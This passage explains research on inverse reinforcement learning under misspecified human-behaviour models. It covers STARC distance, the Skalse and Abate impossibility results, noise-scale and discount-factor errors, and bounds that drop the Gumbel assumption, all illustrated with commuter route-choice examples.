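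The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards, whose scaled versions are at right angles, are about 0.71 apart. A small distance guarantees that a machine guided by the wrong reward loses only a small share of the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, the wrong reward ranks at least one policy above another that is much better.

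In the next example, a commuter chooses every morning between three roads with rewards 0, −1 and −10. The observer assumes a softmax with μ = 1. For a repeated choice like this, the first step of the calculation just subtracts the average reward.

| How the commuter really chooses | Inferred rewards | Right about the best road? | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with μ = 2 | 0, −0.5, −5 | Yes | 0 |
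| Best road 60% of the time, each other road 20% | 0, −1.1, −1.1 | Yes | 0.46 |
| Softmax with μ = 1, but overrates the second road by 1.2 | 0, 0.2, −10 | No | 0.05 |

The commuter in the middle row passes the lenient test of 2023, yet the inferred reward is far from the true one. A car that had to choose between the other two roads would treat rewards of −1 and −10 as equal. The commuter in the last row fails the lenient test, but a car that acts on the inferred reward loses only 1 of a possible 10. The lenient test is therefore the better guide for a machine that can always take the best action, and the STARC distance is better for one that may have to settle for another.

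### Small changes in behaviour

Using this distance, Skalse and Abate prove that a model withstands every slight difference between people's behaviour and its predictions if and only if very different rewards always produce clearly different policies. They then prove that no *continuous* model meets this condition. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward changes the policy only a little. Both softmax models are continuous, and so is almost any realistic alternative.

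The proof uses people who are nearly indifferent between their options. With μ = 1, a driver who prefers the expressway by 0.01 takes it on 50.25% of mornings, and a driver with the opposite preference takes it on 49.75%. Their rewards have a STARC distance of 1, the maximum, but their policies differ by only half a percentage point, so a tiny error in the behavioural model could lead an observer to infer the opposite preference.

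That mistake would make each of the driver's trips 2.4 seconds longer. It counts as a total failure only because the STARC distance divides the loss by the amount at stake, which here is almost nothing. Skalse and Abate grant that the example isn't very worrying by itself, but add that excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, since a reward can be large in ways that don't affect choices. For example, a driver may care a lot about height, which doesn't affect the choice of route, and very little about anything that does.

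Very careful drivers are a more serious problem. Suppose three roads are worth 0, −10 and −20 to one driver, and 0, −20 and −10 to another. With μ = 1, each driver takes the best road on all but about one trip in 22,000. Their behaviour is practically identical, but their rewards have a STARC distance of 0.5. If an observer confuses the two drivers and a car then has to choose between the second and third roads, the wrong choice is worse by 10 units, or 40 minutes.

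### A slightly wrong discount factor

An observer also has to assume how much people discount the future and how their actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate prove that if either assumption is wrong, however slightly, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one. This holds for perfect choice and for both softmax models.

Suppose road A leads straight to the destination and has a reward of −3, while roads B and C lead there one after the other and have a reward of −1 each. The driver discounts the second road by γ = 0.98, so B and C together are worth −1.98. The observer knows the reward of A but assumes γ = 0.99. Every pair of rewards with

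$$r_B + 0.99\,r_C = -1.98$$

then fits the driver's choices equally well. One such pair, −0.99 for B and −1 for C, is nearly right. Another is −198.99 for B and +199 for C. If a car uses that pair and plans with the correct γ of 0.98, it values B and C at −3.97 and takes A, the worse way.

No road has rewards like that, but a loan or a university degree might, since a large benefit at one time offsets a large cost at another. The theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards, so even a tiny error in γ can badly distort the inferred reward. If the observer knows that every reward in this example lies between −10 and 10, the same error changes the value of the two roads by at most 0.1, though errors can still add up over a long sequence of choices. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude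 the true reward.

The error also does no harm here if the car plans with the same wrong γ of 0.99 on the same roads. The mistake in planning then cancels the mistake in inference, so the car values B and C at −1.98 and takes B, as the driver usually does. The harm comes from using the reward elsewhere or with a different discount factor, and the reward was inferred for use in new circumstances.

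A wrong belief about what actions lead to has a similar effect. Skalse and Abate imagine someone on a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal chances. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1, so the person behaves the same way under either. If moves to the left have the same values with the signs reversed, then on a grid where nobody slips, the best direction is right under the first reward and left under the second.

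Leaving options out of the model can distort the inferred reward just as much. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong list of options is sometimes catastrophic. For example, Zimmermann and Frejinger's simulated drivers appeared to prefer long trips when the model left out most of their routes.

Skalse and Abate conclude in their November 2024 paper that none of the standard models is robust to slight errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, or to arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy. They expect new behavioural models to share these weaknesses, because the proofs assume very little about how people choose. Learning μ or adding a bias to the planner would therefore not be enough to restore a general guarantee.

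### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied the same question in 2022, using the Euclidean distance between rewards. According to Skalse and Abate, many of the 2022 results assume *strong log-concavity*, which means that the log-likelihood curves downwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction around its peak. Under this assumption, a small change in people's choice frequencies moves the best-fitting reward by at most a proportional amount.

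For two roads chosen with probabilities π and 1 − π, the effect of a small change dπ on the inferred gap in value is

$$dv = \frac{\mu\, d\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

When drivers use both roads equally, an error of one percentage point changes the inferred gap by 0.04μ. When they take one road on 1% of trips but the observer sees 2% because of the model's error, the inferred gap changes by 0.70μ. If the true gap never exceeds 2μ, an error of one percentage point changes the inferred gap by at most about 0.1μ.

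Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues don't say whether strong log-concavity usually holds, and that their analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward. An observer who allows every reward can't meet either condition, because the likelihood stays the same when the reward changes in ways that don't affect choices. The conditions are more plausible for a model like the one for Borlänge, with four weights and thousands of choices, as long as drivers often take the less attractive options. The Euclidean distance also has an advantage when a unit of reward has a fixed meaning, such as four minutes. A small Euclidean distance then means that little time is lost, whereas the STARC distance can reach its maximum for a difference of 2.4 seconds.

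These results support using the recursive logit to estimate a few well-chosen preferences of drivers. They give much less support for using it with a flexible reward, such as a neural network, or with people who almost never reveal how they rank their second and third choices.

### A wrong noise scale, and a bias that remains

The noise scale is the one thing about which both softmax models can be wrong without failing the strict test. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens to the reward. If the observer assumes μ and the demonstrator's true noise scale is μ_D, the inferred reward is the true reward multiplied by μ/μ_D. The resulting loss is at most

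$$\left(\frac{\mu}{\mu_D} - 1\right)^2 C,$$

where C depends on the true reward and on how strongly choices respond to it.

Suppose the expressway is better by 1 and the observer assumes μ = 1. If the driver's true noise scale is 0.8, the inferred gap is 1.25 and the loss is 0.0057, or 1.4 seconds per trip. If the true noise scale is 0.67, the inferred gap is 1.5 and the loss is 0.021, or 5 seconds per trip. Doubling the error in the inferred gap, from 0.25 to 0.5, makes the loss almost four times as large, but it is still very small.

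Even this loss occurs only if the machine itself chooses by a softmax and counts entropy as a benefit. A car that always takes the better road loses nothing, because only the scale of the reward is wrong. Ghosal and colleagues found more harm from a wrong μ, but their observer had only five pieces of feedback about the unknown reward.

Villin and colleagues also consider demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the goal. They assume that such a person acts like a softmax chooser whose reward is close to the true one and the same in every environment. Part of the resulting loss comes from limited data and shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The rest is proportional to what the demonstrator loses by being mistaken, and it remains however many demonstrations there are. The machine ends up doing roughly as well as the person it learned from, which is little help to designers who want it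 to correct that person's mistakes.

The guarantee also requires the mistaken reward to be extremely close to the true one. With the experiments' settings of 100 steps per demonstration and a noise scale of 0.05, the permitted difference is about 0.000005 for rewards whose total size is at most 1. This limit is probably far stricter than necessary, since the loss in the two-road example grew roughly with the square of the mismatch even when μ was off by half. But a person with present bias or a false belief about one bridge may not resemble a softmax chooser with any nearby reward, and the guarantee then does not apply.

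One method, meant mainly to reduce the data needed, has the observer choose the environments in which to watch an expert. In simulations it required up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods, but the simulated experts chose exactly as the softmax model assumes. Statistically efficient estimators from December 2025 also assume softmax choice. Methods like these help an observer infer the reward implied by the softmax model from less data, whether or not that reward is correct.

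### Working without the Gumbel assumption

An observer who doesn't trust the Gumbel distribution can report a range of answers instead of one. In 2023, the economists Christensen and Connault proposed calculating bounds over all shock distributions that are close to the assumed one. Suppose "close" means that the probability of any event differs by at most five percentage points from its probability under Gumbel shocks. If a driver takes the expressway on 73% of mornings, the softmax estimate of the gap in value is 1.0μ, and the bounds are 0.76μ and 1.27μ. The range is much wider when one option is rarely chosen. For the commuter who took the expressway on 249 mornings out of 250, the softmax estimate is 5.5μ, but the gap could be anything above 2.9μ.

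In a sequential model, changing the shock distribution also changes the value of every junction, and the log-sum formula no longer applies. The researcher must also decide how far the distribution may depart from Gumbel. The drivers who undervalued the bridge by 2 crossed it 12% of the time, although it was as good as the other route. To allow for a misjudgement of that size, the observer would have to widen the margin from five percentage points to 46, and could then conclude only that the bridge isn't better by more than 0.33μ.

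Another approach drops the noise distribution altogether and assumes only that the demonstrator's policy isn't too costly. If J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under reward r, the observer keeps every reward for which the demonstrator's policy π_D satisfies

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_D) \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose ε is 0.27, or about 65 seconds per trip. For the driver who takes the expressway on 73% of mornings, the expressway may be from 0.37 worse to 1.0 better than the river road. For the commuter who takes it on 249 mornings out of 250, the range is from 0.27 worse to 67 better. Either road could be better in both cases, and a reward of zero everywhere always fits. A car can still sensibly choose the road with the smaller worst-case loss, which is the expressway in both cases.

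For the drivers who undervalue the bridge, the range runs from the bridge route being 2.3 worse than the other route to 0.3 better. This range includes the true answer, that the two routes are equally good, whereas the softmax with μ = 1 gives only a single, wrong value, that the bridge route is 2 worse.

The observer still has to choose ε, and it must be large if the walker makes large errors. The walker who stops at the reward of 6 on 73% of walks, instead of going on to the 10, loses 2.9 on average. If ε is that large, the observer can conclude only that the far reward is between 4 better and 11 worse than the near one. That range now includes the true difference, but a machine that minimises its largest possible loss will still take the walker to the 6.
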